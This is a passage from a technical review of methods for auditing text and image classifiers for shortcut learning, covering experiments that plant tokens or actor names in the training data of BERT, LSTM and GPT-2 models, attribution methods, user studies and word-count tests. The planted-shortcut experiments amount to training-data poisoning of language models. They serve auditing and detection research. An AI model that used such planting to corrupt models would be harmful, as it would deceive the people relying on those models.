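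The main measure was precision at k, the share of the k highest-scored tokens that belong to the shortcut:

precision at k = (1/N) Σ |top k tokens ∩ planted tokens| / k

The sum runs over N test texts, and k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. For BERT, the precision across the three datasets was:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
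| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 partial texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The LSTM gave a very different order:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
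| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 partial texts | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient norm, which many researchers had considered too simple, was the best method for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

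Methods that found single-token shortcuts did not reliably find harder ones. In the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut but had a precision of only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB reviews. A precision near 0.5 with two planted tokens often means that a method found one and missed the other. The team therefore also recorded how far down the ranking a reader would have to go to see the whole shortcut. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB reviews with BERT, a reader would need the top 97 tokens on average with LIME and the top 2 with the gradient norm, although their precisions were similar, at 0.77 and 0.87.

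LIME's precision also depended on how it removed words. For the token-in-context shortcut in SST-2, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with BERT's "unknown word" token and 0.62 when it used [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers had seen the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but never [MASK].

### How much weight the precision figures can bear

Each figure comes from one trained model and one run. Changing only the random seed can change a large part of a token ranking, so a difference such as 0.96 versus 0.99 may be due to chance. The contrast between the norm and the mean of BERT's gradients is more reliable because it appeared in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, each with its own trained model.

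A method with low precision on individual texts may still be good enough for auditing a corpus. The worst result for the single-token shortcut came from integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which ranked the token first in 29% of SST-2 texts, compared with about 6% for a random ranking. At that rate, a token that appears in 1,000 texts would rank first in about 290 of them. No ordinary word is likely to match that, although a full stop might if the method tends to give full stops high scores. Bastings and colleagues did not combine scores over a corpus, so they did not test whether an auditor would have noticed the token that way.

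Their results also seem to contradict those from retraining. In the retraining tests, which used RoBERTa, integrated gradients with a zero baseline beat the gradient norm on both sets of film reviews. In the shortcut tests, which used BERT, they did much worse than the norm. The difference in models may explain this, or the way the norm was computed, since Madsen and colleagues took it over the whole vocabulary instead of the embedding dimensions. The sign of the scores may matter too. Masking only the words that support a review's label should hurt a classifier most, and a norm can't single them out. In a text with a planted shortcut, one or two tokens contain almost everything relevant to the label, so a missing sign matters little. None of these explanations has been tested, but the last one suggests using norms to look for a few decisive tokens and signed scores to find out which label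 they support.

### "Dragon", "lizard" and the effect of averaging

Pezeshkpour and colleagues had run a similar experiment with much worse results. In the first preprint of their paper, they added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the SST training examples. The planted word got the highest score in only 12.1% of cases with gradients from BERT and 13.5% with integrated gradients. The texts had about 20 tokens each, so picking a token at random would find the planted word about 5% of the time.

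Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced each token's gradient to one number by averaging it, to keep the sign, instead of taking the norm. Bastings and colleagues blame this choice. Averaging clearly works badly for BERT, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Bastings and colleagues averaged gradients, they still found a single planted token in SST-2 41% to 43% of the time, more than three times as often as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did. Bastings and colleagues did not test averaged integrated gradients.

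The classifier may explain the remaining gap. "Dragon" always agreed with the review it appeared in, so the classifier could predict the label from ordinary words such as "superb" and may have relied little on the planted word. Bastings and colleagues ruled this out by letting the shortcut contradict the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not separately check how much the classifier relied on "dragon" and "lizard", so some of the low scores may have been faithful. Deleting the planted words would have shown whether the predictions depended on them, and scoring the same classifier with gradient norms would have isolated the effect of averaging.

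Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test a different approach, which they call training-feature attribution. It looks for telltale tokens in the training examples behind a prediction instead of in the text being classified. The auditor first ranks the training examples, either by their estimated influence on the prediction or by how similar BERT's representations of them are to its representation of the new text. In one version, the auditor then scores the tokens in the top and bottom 10% of examples, takes the highest-scoring token from each example and counts which tokens appear most often. In another, the auditor trains a linear classifier on word counts to tell the top 10% from the bottom 10%, then picks out the words with the largest weights.

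The team tested these methods on the planted words, on ratings in IMDB reviews, and on sentence pairs that a classifier wrongly labelled as entailments, presumably because the hypothesis reused words from the premise. The table shows how often each method succeeded, in per cent:

| Method | Planted word ranked first | Rating in the top five | Shared word ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients alone | 12 | 64 | not tested |
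| Integrated gradients alone | 14 | 78 | not tested |
| Similar examples and gradients | 49 | 84 | 72 |
| Similar examples and integrated gradients | 47 | 53 | 81 |
| Similar examples and word counts | 99 | 99 | not tested |
| Influential examples and gradients | 51 | 98 | 38 |
| Influential examples and integrated gradients | 30 | 78 | 40 |
| Influential examples and word counts | 67 | 48 | not tested |

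Random selection found a shared word 17% of the time. Token scores for the test sentence alone could hardly have revealed this pattern, because the whole hypothesis was made of words that also appeared in the premise, and a perfect method would have highlighted every word in it.

The most successful method in the first two columns uses no token scores. It finds training texts that resemble the new text in the classifier's representation and counts their words. The comparison is uneven, though, because the combined methods use hundreds of training texts, while plain gradients use only one. Adding up plain token scores over many texts would have been a fairer comparison, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not include it in this test.

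### Actor names as rarer shortcuts

The planted tokens described so far were common and predicted the label perfectly. Eshuijs and colleagues wanted shortcuts whose strength they could vary, so they used the names of actors in IMDB reviews. They cut each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where they could find one, and replaced the name in a small number of the 24,862 training reviews. They put the name of an arbitrarily chosen "good" actor, such as Morgan Freeman, in positive reviews and that of a "bad" one, such as Adam Sandler, in negative reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the reviews to answer whether each was positive or negative.

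With shortcuts in 0.3% of the training reviews, the classifiers labelled test reviews correctly this often, averaged over four pairs of actors:

| True label | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 33% | 70% | 87% |

A name that contradicted the review lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. In one place the paper describes this setting as 0.03%, or 72 reviews, but 72 out of 24,862 is 0.3%.

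The detailed results for negative reviews show large differences between actors that are lost in the averages. At a frequency of 0.3%, inserting Morgan Freeman's name lowered accuracy by 24 points, and inserting Meryl Streep's lowered it by 51. At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, Freeman's and Cate Blanchett's names each lowered it by about 15 points, but Streep's and Tom Hanks's each lowered it by less than one. At 1%, the classifiers misclassified 93% to 99% of negative reviews with a good actor. Each pair of actors had one training run per frequency, so some of the variation may come from the seed rather than the name.

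Eshuijs and colleagues also tested imperfect shortcuts by putting some of the names, at a frequency of 0.1%, into reviews with the opposite label. When only 80% of a name's appearances matched its label, a contradictory name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A word can therefore affect a classifier even if it appears in only a couple of dozen training texts and several of them have the opposite label. Such a word would rank near the bottom of any list that sums scores over the corpus.

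### Head-based token attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect inside GPT-2 with a form of activation patching, using texts with a shortcut name and texts with a neutral one. A few attention heads in the last layers mattered most. They attended more to the shortcut name than to other names and pushed the output directly towards the label associated with it.

This led to a new method, head-based token attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label, then scores each token by what it contributes to them:

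sᵢ = Σ Aᵢ × Dᵢ

The sum runs over the selected heads. Aᵢ is the attention weight from the last prompt token to token i, and Dᵢ is how much the information passed on from token i would raise one label's logit above the other's. If a head's attention weight on "Sandler" is 0.6 and Dᵢ is 3 in favour of "negative", the head adds 1.8 to the name's score. A full stop with an attention weight of 0.3 but a Dᵢ of only 0.1 gets 0.03, so an attention sink without information about the label scores low.

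Eshuijs and colleagues scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the bad actor and once with a random name, and measured how well each method's scores separated shortcut names from random ones. HTA and LIME did better than integrated gradients across the shortcut frequencies. HTA and LIME had about the same AUROC, which is the probability that a shortcut name outscores a random name. HTA had a larger Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread.

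Cohen's d matters because AUROC stops rising once two groups barely overlap. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, a Cohen's d of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, and doubling it to 4 raises the AUROC only to 0.998. A wide gap between the groups makes it easier to choose a threshold from a small sample. HTA also needs only one model run per text, while LIME took at least 1,000.

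The test favored HTA in some respects. Eshuijs and colleagues evaluated the method on the same models and the same kind of shortcut they had used to develop it. They did not include the gradient norm, the best method for BERT in the earlier experiments. They also compared one name with another and did not report how often a shortcut name outscored every other word in its review, as it would need to for an auditor to find it.

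Switching off the selected heads gives firmer evidence that the shortcut depends on them. It reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a contradictory name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point.

In reviews without planted names, HTA and LIME each ranked 29 sentiment words in their top fives, against 16 for integrated gradients. In one review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", HTA ranked "10" highest, while LIME ranked "vampire" highest and integrated gradients "annoy". HTA scored "10" above "4" because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the meaning of the rating is complete only at "10".

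For the same reason, HTA may lead an auditor to focus on punctuation. It scores what the model has stored at a token's position by the last layers, and a full stop can hold a summary of the sentence before it. In the example above, a full stop with 0.3 of the attention and a label difference of 2 would score 0.6, although all the evidence came from the words. Eshuijs and colleagues warn about this problem and expect it mainly when a classifier reads the whole sentence instead of relying on a shortcut. A high HTA score on a full stop could therefore be a sign that the classifier is working properly.

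### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

The three experiments differ from one another, and from a typical natural shortcut, in how easy they made it for the classifier to learn the pattern:

| Study | Share of training texts | Matches the label | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | About 17% | Always | New tokens, sometimes against the review's own sentiment |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | 30% | Always | Real words that agree with the review's own sentiment |
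| Eshuijs and colleagues | 0.01% to 1% | Always, or at lower rates such as 80% | Actor names |

A rating in a film review is more like "dragon" than like the new tokens, because it nearly always agrees with the rest of the text. It also has meanings from pretraining, which an invented token lacks. A classifier can learn an invented token only from the shortcut examples, which could make the token's gradients unusually large. This might make the gradient norm look better than it is, although nobody has checked.

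The ranking of methods can change between planted and natural shortcuts. In the tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, combining influential examples with word counts came second at finding the planted words and last at finding the ratings. The change in order is a reason for caution, although the figures are not directly comparable because the two tests used different cut-offs, the top token and the top five.

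Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests of faithfulness they reviewed. But they object that a classifier may work very differently on texts with a shortcut and texts without one, so the results apply only to finding shortcuts of a known kind. This is less of a drawback for an auditor, who is looking for shortcuts, than for someone who wants to explain ordinary predictions. However, the tester also knows what to look for, and experiments on images suggest that this knowledge makes a big difference. The planted shortcuts were also all words or tokens, whereas a difference in text length or in the number of answers per question has no single token that a method could rank first.

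The evidence also comes from small models. The BERT model that Bastings and colleagues used has 109 million parameters, and GPT-2 is of the same generation. No one seems to have repeated their full set of tests on models with billions of parameters. Huang and Chan ran deletion tests on such models, but without a known answer to check the attributions against. The ranking of methods changed completely between an LSTM and BERT, so it could change again on larger models.

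An auditor can close part of this gap by planting a shortcut in the dataset under audit. In the protocol of Bastings and colleagues, the auditor decides what kind of shortcut the data might contain, plants one like it, and picks the method that finds it best. For a realistic test, the planted token should be an existing word that agrees with the label in most but not all cases. The auditor can then lower the word's frequency, for example from 1% of the training texts to 0.3% and 0.1%, and note at what frequency it drops out of the top 20 in the corpus ranking. At each frequency, swapping the word in test texts shows whether the classifier still relies on it. If the predictions change but the word is no longer in the top 20, the audit would miss natural shortcuts of that frequency.

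## Finding shortcuts that nobody has named in advance

Unlike experimenters who plant a shortcut, someone auditing a real dataset usually doesn't know which tokens should score highest.

An auditor who suspects that a film review classifier relies on ratings can check fairly easily by going straight to the reviews that contain them. An auditor without that suspicion has to come across such a review, notice the rating's attribution score and recognise it as a problem. If a shortcut appears in 1% of texts, an auditor who reads the explanations of 50 random texts has a 61% chance of never seeing it. If it appears in 0.3% of texts, the frequency at which planted actor names already changed many predictions, the chance is 86%.

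Auditors mostly need attribution to find shortcuts they don't already suspect. If they suspect a token, they can test it by editing the text, without computing any scores. The hospital audit could not find unsuspected shortcuts because it used a fixed word list.

### X-rays with a hospital tag

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations on image classifiers. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised ten dog breeds. The team added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

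To check whether a network relied on a signal, the team added the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes. They classified the network as defective if more than 85% of the predictions moved to the class with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for each signal and class.

The team then compared heatmaps, which show the attribution score of each pixel. Its similarity measure is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for two unrelated photographs. It made four comparisons:

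- **Known signal:** the defective network's heatmap for a tagged image, compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the heatmaps of the defective and the sound network for images without a tag. A high value is bad, because nothing in the heatmaps would alert an auditor who had no tagged images.
- **False alarm:** the heatmaps of both networks for tagged images. A high value is bad, because the sound network looks defective.
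- **False alarm, ideal map:** the sound network's heatmap for a tagged image, compared with the ideal map. A high value means that the heatmap marks a tag the network doesn't use.

These are the results for the tag, in the order bone age, knees, dogs:

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 |
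| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, marked the known tag best, but it also marked the tag in sound networks. On dogs, the plain gradient's heatmaps resembled the ideal map more closely for the sound network (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71), so a highlighted tag did not show whether the network relied on it. Integrated gradients separated the two networks fairly well on bone age (0.67 and 0.46) but hardly at all on dogs (0.79 and 0.77).

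Some of these false alarms may be partly correct, because a network can respond slightly to a tag without changing its prediction, and the 10% limit applies only to changed predictions.

The unknown-signal figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the methods do not reveal a signal the auditor doesn't know about. But they also describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks' heatmaps differed for three of the four methods. The tag may not be the cause, since a new random seed alone can change attribution scores considerably. An auditor also doesn't normally have a sound copy of the network for comparison.

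With the blurred background, the methods did badly even when the signal was known. Similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

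Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training images, concept scores or, in the control condition, only the predictions. The concept scores came from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, for which the user supplies example images. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the team reports a statistically significant result:

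| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the defective model with any method. With a warning, only those who saw TCAV scores did.

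The explanations still lowered ratings of the defective model. Participants without a warning gave it a median of 3 if they saw an explanation and 4 if they saw only predictions. But those who saw influential images also gave the sound model a 3, so these images made them more sceptical without helping them tell the models apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, participants gave the sound model a 4 and the defective one a 3. A rating of 3 might be enough to make an auditor look more closely, although it would not show that the tag was the reason.

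TCAV also depends on knowing what to test, because it can score the tag only if somebody has thought of the tag and collected images that contain it.

### What carries over to text

Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and do not claim that their results hold for other kinds of data. The same basic difficulty arises in text, because an auditor who reads only reviews without ratings will not see a rating highlighted.

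False alarms matter in text too, and an auditor can measure them. For example, the auditor can train a classifier on data in which a planted token is equally common in both classes, so it doesn't help predict the class, and record how often the attribution method still ranks the token first. Suppose the method ranks the token first in 90% of texts when a classifier relies on it and in 60% when a classifier doesn't. An auditor who initially saw a 10% chance that a classifier relied on the token should raise that estimate to only 14% after seeing the token ranked first in one text. If the false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 60%, the same observation would raise the estimate to 67%.

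The similarity figures do not carry over to text, because they compare images pixel by pixel. But text has the advantage that the same word can be counted wherever it appears, whereas a tag may cover different pixels in every image. Ranking tokens across the corpus can therefore reveal one that a reader of single explanations would miss or dismiss.

In text, the closest equivalent to the blur is a property of the whole passage, such as its length or style, rather than of any single token.

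### A signal that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier trained to predict whether a single explanation came from a defective model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on new models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

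For each shortcut, the team trained 100 defective and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. The shortcut was a small square in the corner, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. Explanations from 70 networks of each kind served to train the classifier, and explanations from the other 30 to test it. The table shows the scores on two datasets, flat shapes first and three-dimensional shapes second:

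| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients identified the defective networks at least 98% of the time, even on images that contained no shortcut and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could have used to do the same.

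Unlike the earlier measures, the score has the same meaning for every type of explanation and shows when an explanation is worthless. Cardozo and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial heatmaps for networks that relied on a stripe. On the measure used by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps of pure noise got 0.965 for the known signal, close to the perfect 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The divergence scores were 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for the ideal heatmaps, which fell short of 1 because both kinds of network had the same heatmap for some images.

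The reply still doesn't give auditors a way to find unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from 70 defective networks that all had the same shortcut as the test networks. An auditor with one suspicious model has no such collection, and anyone able to build one would already know the shortcut. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on a stripe and test it on networks that rely on noise.

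The two studies are therefore compatible. Explanations may contain traces of a shortcut that people looking at them one by one cannot recognise.

### Grouping explanations first

Software can group many explanations before anyone inspects them, which may reveal patterns that people overlook in single explanations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced an influential version of this, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for each image, links similar heatmaps in a network, and divides the network into clusters. The auditor then looks at the clusters instead of thousands of images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) justifies grouping on the grounds that a few acceptable heatmaps cannot show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. In its example,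 half of the handwritten zeros are red and the other digits are white, so a model may have two strategies for recognising a zero.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and averages the heatmaps in each cluster. Texts do not line up by position, because the tenth token plays a different part in every text. An auditor could instead list the share of attribution that each word receives in each text, then cluster the texts by these lists. Reviews in which digits receive most of the attribution might then form their own cluster.

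Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) group by class in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, 196 in this study, and processes them as tokens. The team removed one patch at a time and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct class. People had drawn a box around the object, and the team divided the largest drop from a patch outside the box by the largest drop from a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

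Averaging the ratio by class showed which classes to inspect. Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest averages in all three models, ranging from 2.6 to 5.0. The team then examined several hundred images with high ratios and found watermarks, people in sports photographs and inconsistent labels, without having to specify any of them beforehand.

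A high ratio is weak evidence on its own, especially for small objects. If influence were spread over the patches at random, the chance that the most influential patch lies outside the box would equal the share of patches outside it. For an object that fills one patch, that chance is 99.5%. This may partly explain why pucks and ping-pong balls lead the list. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the ratio against known shortcuts. To use the method on text, people would also have to mark which words legitimately support the label.

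### Turning explanations into descriptions

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, did test their method on known shortcuts. They trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Their method has four steps:

1. Mask short segments of each recording to find out which ones affect the prediction, and keep the most important 10%.
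2. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
3. Have a language model condense the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five recurring concepts that are absent from the other classes.
4. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six models support.

For four of the five pairs, the classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the accompanying sound, which suggests that it had learned the shortcut. The method named three of the four:

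| Target and accompanying sound | Shortcut learned? | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | Yes | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | Yes | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | Yes | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | Yes | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | No | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

For birds, it found only a "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to identify by listening to the recordings.

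Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted only the accompanying sounds they had chosen. The classifier trained on applause without laughter produced "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The researchers trace the beep to music that breaks off abruptly and the explosion to a misheard burst of clapping. An auditor who didn't know which shortcut to expect would have had to investigate all three. The test is also small, with one classifier for each version of each pair.

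The last three steps could work on text too. A language model could read the highest-scored passages from each class and describe what they have in common, which might reveal that "7/10" and "four stars" are the same kind of clue. Nobody seems to have tested this on text classifiers with known shortcuts.

### Searching texts without attribution

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model instead of attribution scores to find shortcuts. The model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that statistical tests associate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Edits to the texts then show whether the classifier depends on those patterns.

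In online comments labelled for toxicity, this search produced ten patterns, six of which contained words for demographic groups. These covered all of the eight groups annotated in the dataset except "male" and "female", although the search did not use the annotations. A ranking of single words by their association with the labels put ten insults at the top and found none of the groups.

The method also recovered well-known artifacts in natural language inference, such as negation in contradictions. This is weaker evidence of discovery, because the language model's training data probably included descriptions of them.

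On IMDB reviews, the search found ten patterns. Eight occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the patterns were sentiment words, which belong to the task. But BERT classifiers trained on IMDB can rely on ratings, so the search missed a shortcut unless this classifier ignored ratings.

It misses shortcuts that a simple program can't express, such as topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava compared it with word statistics and with unfiltered suggestions from a language model, but not with attribution scores, so it is unclear which approach would find more shortcuts.

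### User studies on text

No user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people can discover an unnamed shortcut in a text classifier. The closest is a small experiment in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), but its annotators were told which problem to look for. Six annotators looked at 48 comments with token scores from hate speech classifiers and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The team replaced words for one racial group with words for another and compared the ratings with how much each prediction changed.

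The correlation was 0.43 when annotators saw how large an effect removing each token had, and 0.34 when they also saw the direction of the effect. It was only 0.12 for gradient times input with the L2 norm, although annotators found those explanations the easiest to interpret. If the correlations come from 48 independent comments, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.43 result is about 0.17 to 0.64, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

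*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) shows participants the five words that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a textbook passage. It measures their trust in the classifier and how accurate they think it is, but not whether they can find a shortcut.

An older study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, from 2021, came closer. They inserted artifacts into IMDB reviews and asked users to identify them using different attribution methods. Users who saw only influential training examples spent the least time on the task, mostly because they gave up early. The study left out word counts and other methods that examine only the data, because it was about explaining particular mistakes. It therefore doesn't show whether attribution helps people discover more than a table of word frequencies would.

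## Checking an audit by counting tokens and editing texts

An auditor can look for associations by counting tokens and test reliance by editing texts, without computing attribution scores. Haimes and colleagues began counting tokens after their attribution scores were repeatedly high for full stops.

### Ranking words by their counts

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ranked the words in SNLI by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

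PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The fraction is how often the word and the class occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 100 texts, and 65 of them belong to one of two equally large classes. Its PMI for that class is log(0.65/0.5) = 0.26. A word that appears in only one text gets log(1/0.5) = 0.69, so a plain PMI ranking puts many rare words near the top. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts, which pulls the PMI of rare words towards zero.

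Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced this adjustment with a significance test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that fall in the class, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the class are unrelated. If a word occurs 100 times and 65 of those occurrences fall in one of two balanced classes, z = 0.15/0.05 = 3.

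The three measures can each put a different word first:

| Texts in the class | PMI | PMI with 100 added to each count | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | **0.69** | 0.005 | 1 |
| 65 of 100 | 0.26 | **0.10** | 3 |
| 5,300 of 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | **6** |

In a search through 1,000 unrelated words, about three would reach a z of 3 or −3 by chance, so a z of 3 looks less convincing there than for a word the auditor had in mind from the start. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. At an overall level of 5%, each of the 1,000 words must be significant at the 0.005% level, which requires a z of about 4.06, so the word with 65 out of 100 fails.

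A word that fails the test may still be imbalanced. If its true share is 65%, a word in 100 texts has only about a one in eight chance of passing, and it would need to appear in about 183 texts for an observed share of 65% to pass. A word in 10,000 texts passes with a share just above 52%, so large datasets produce long lists of common words with slight imbalances. When Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for "neutral".

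*CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a test set of commonsense statements, ran the same test on 3,852 words, ignoring those that occurred fewer than 20 times. It flagged 83 words and concluded that they did little harm because they were infrequent. That is reasonable for the overall quality of a test set, but less reassuring about a model trained on similar data. Planted actor names changed many of GPT-2's predictions even though they appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews.

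### Counting occurrences or texts

Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance of a word separately. The z-test treats these appearances as independent, but a writer who uses a word once is likely to use it again. Suppose the 100 occurrences come from 20 texts with five each, and 13 of the texts are in one class. The share is still 65%, but counting each text once lowers z from 3 to 1.3.

Counting the texts that contain a token misses differences in how often the token appears within each text. If every text contains at least one full stop, the full stop appears in 100% of the texts in both classes, even if one class has twice as many per text. For such tokens, the auditor can compare the average number per text in each class, then shuffle the labels of whole texts many times to see how large a difference arises by chance.

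The auditor also has to keep the tokens being tested. Gardner and colleagues removed all punctuation before counting, so their test could not have flagged a full stop.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should predict the label, since a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a scathing review. They therefore call every word that passes their test an artifact.

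They trace the imbalances to the way people select or write texts. In their model, a person draws texts from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a text combines a certain word with the less expected label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. The share of the word's texts with the expected label is then

1 / (2 − r),

which is 50% when r is 0, about 56% when r is 0.2, and 100% when r is 1. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged while the threshold for significance falls, so the number of flagged words grows with the dataset. Two datasets of different sizes can't be compared by the number of words that fail the test.

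*Informativeness and Invariance* disputes the premise with a model of short restaurant reviews, such as "the pizza was delicious". "Pizza" may be associated with praise because the reviewers like pizza. Changing it to "sushi" wouldn't alter the sentiment, so a classifier that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people with other tastes. "Delicious" is associated with praise because of what it means. The counts for the two words look alike, so telling which word is a problem requires knowledge of the task.

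The premise matters most when repairing a dataset. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, while too much removes meaningful signal. An auditor can use the z-test without the premise, as long as they treat a high z as a sign of association, not as proof that the association is spurious.

### Patterns that word counts miss

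In the restaurant model, a word can also matter even when it is equally common in both classes. Suppose half of the reviews in each class contain a negation. "Delicious" then appears as often in bad reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in good ones, and so does "wasn't". Neither word alone predicts the class, but changing either one reverses the review's sentiment.

Counting pairs of words would reveal this pattern but require a stricter significance threshold. A vocabulary of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, and testing them all raises the Bonferroni threshold to a z of about 5.3. Counting pairs without regard to order would still miss a shortcut that depends on which of two tokens comes first.

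Single-word counts can also mislead an auditor about the words they do flag. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian inference dataset, "salah" had one of the highest PMI values. On its own it means "wrong", but the dataset's creators found that it was sometimes part of "salah satu" ("one of").

Other patterns don't involve a particular word. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and that entailments tended to be short. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Simple counts can measure both patterns, but only if somebody thinks to check length and overlap.

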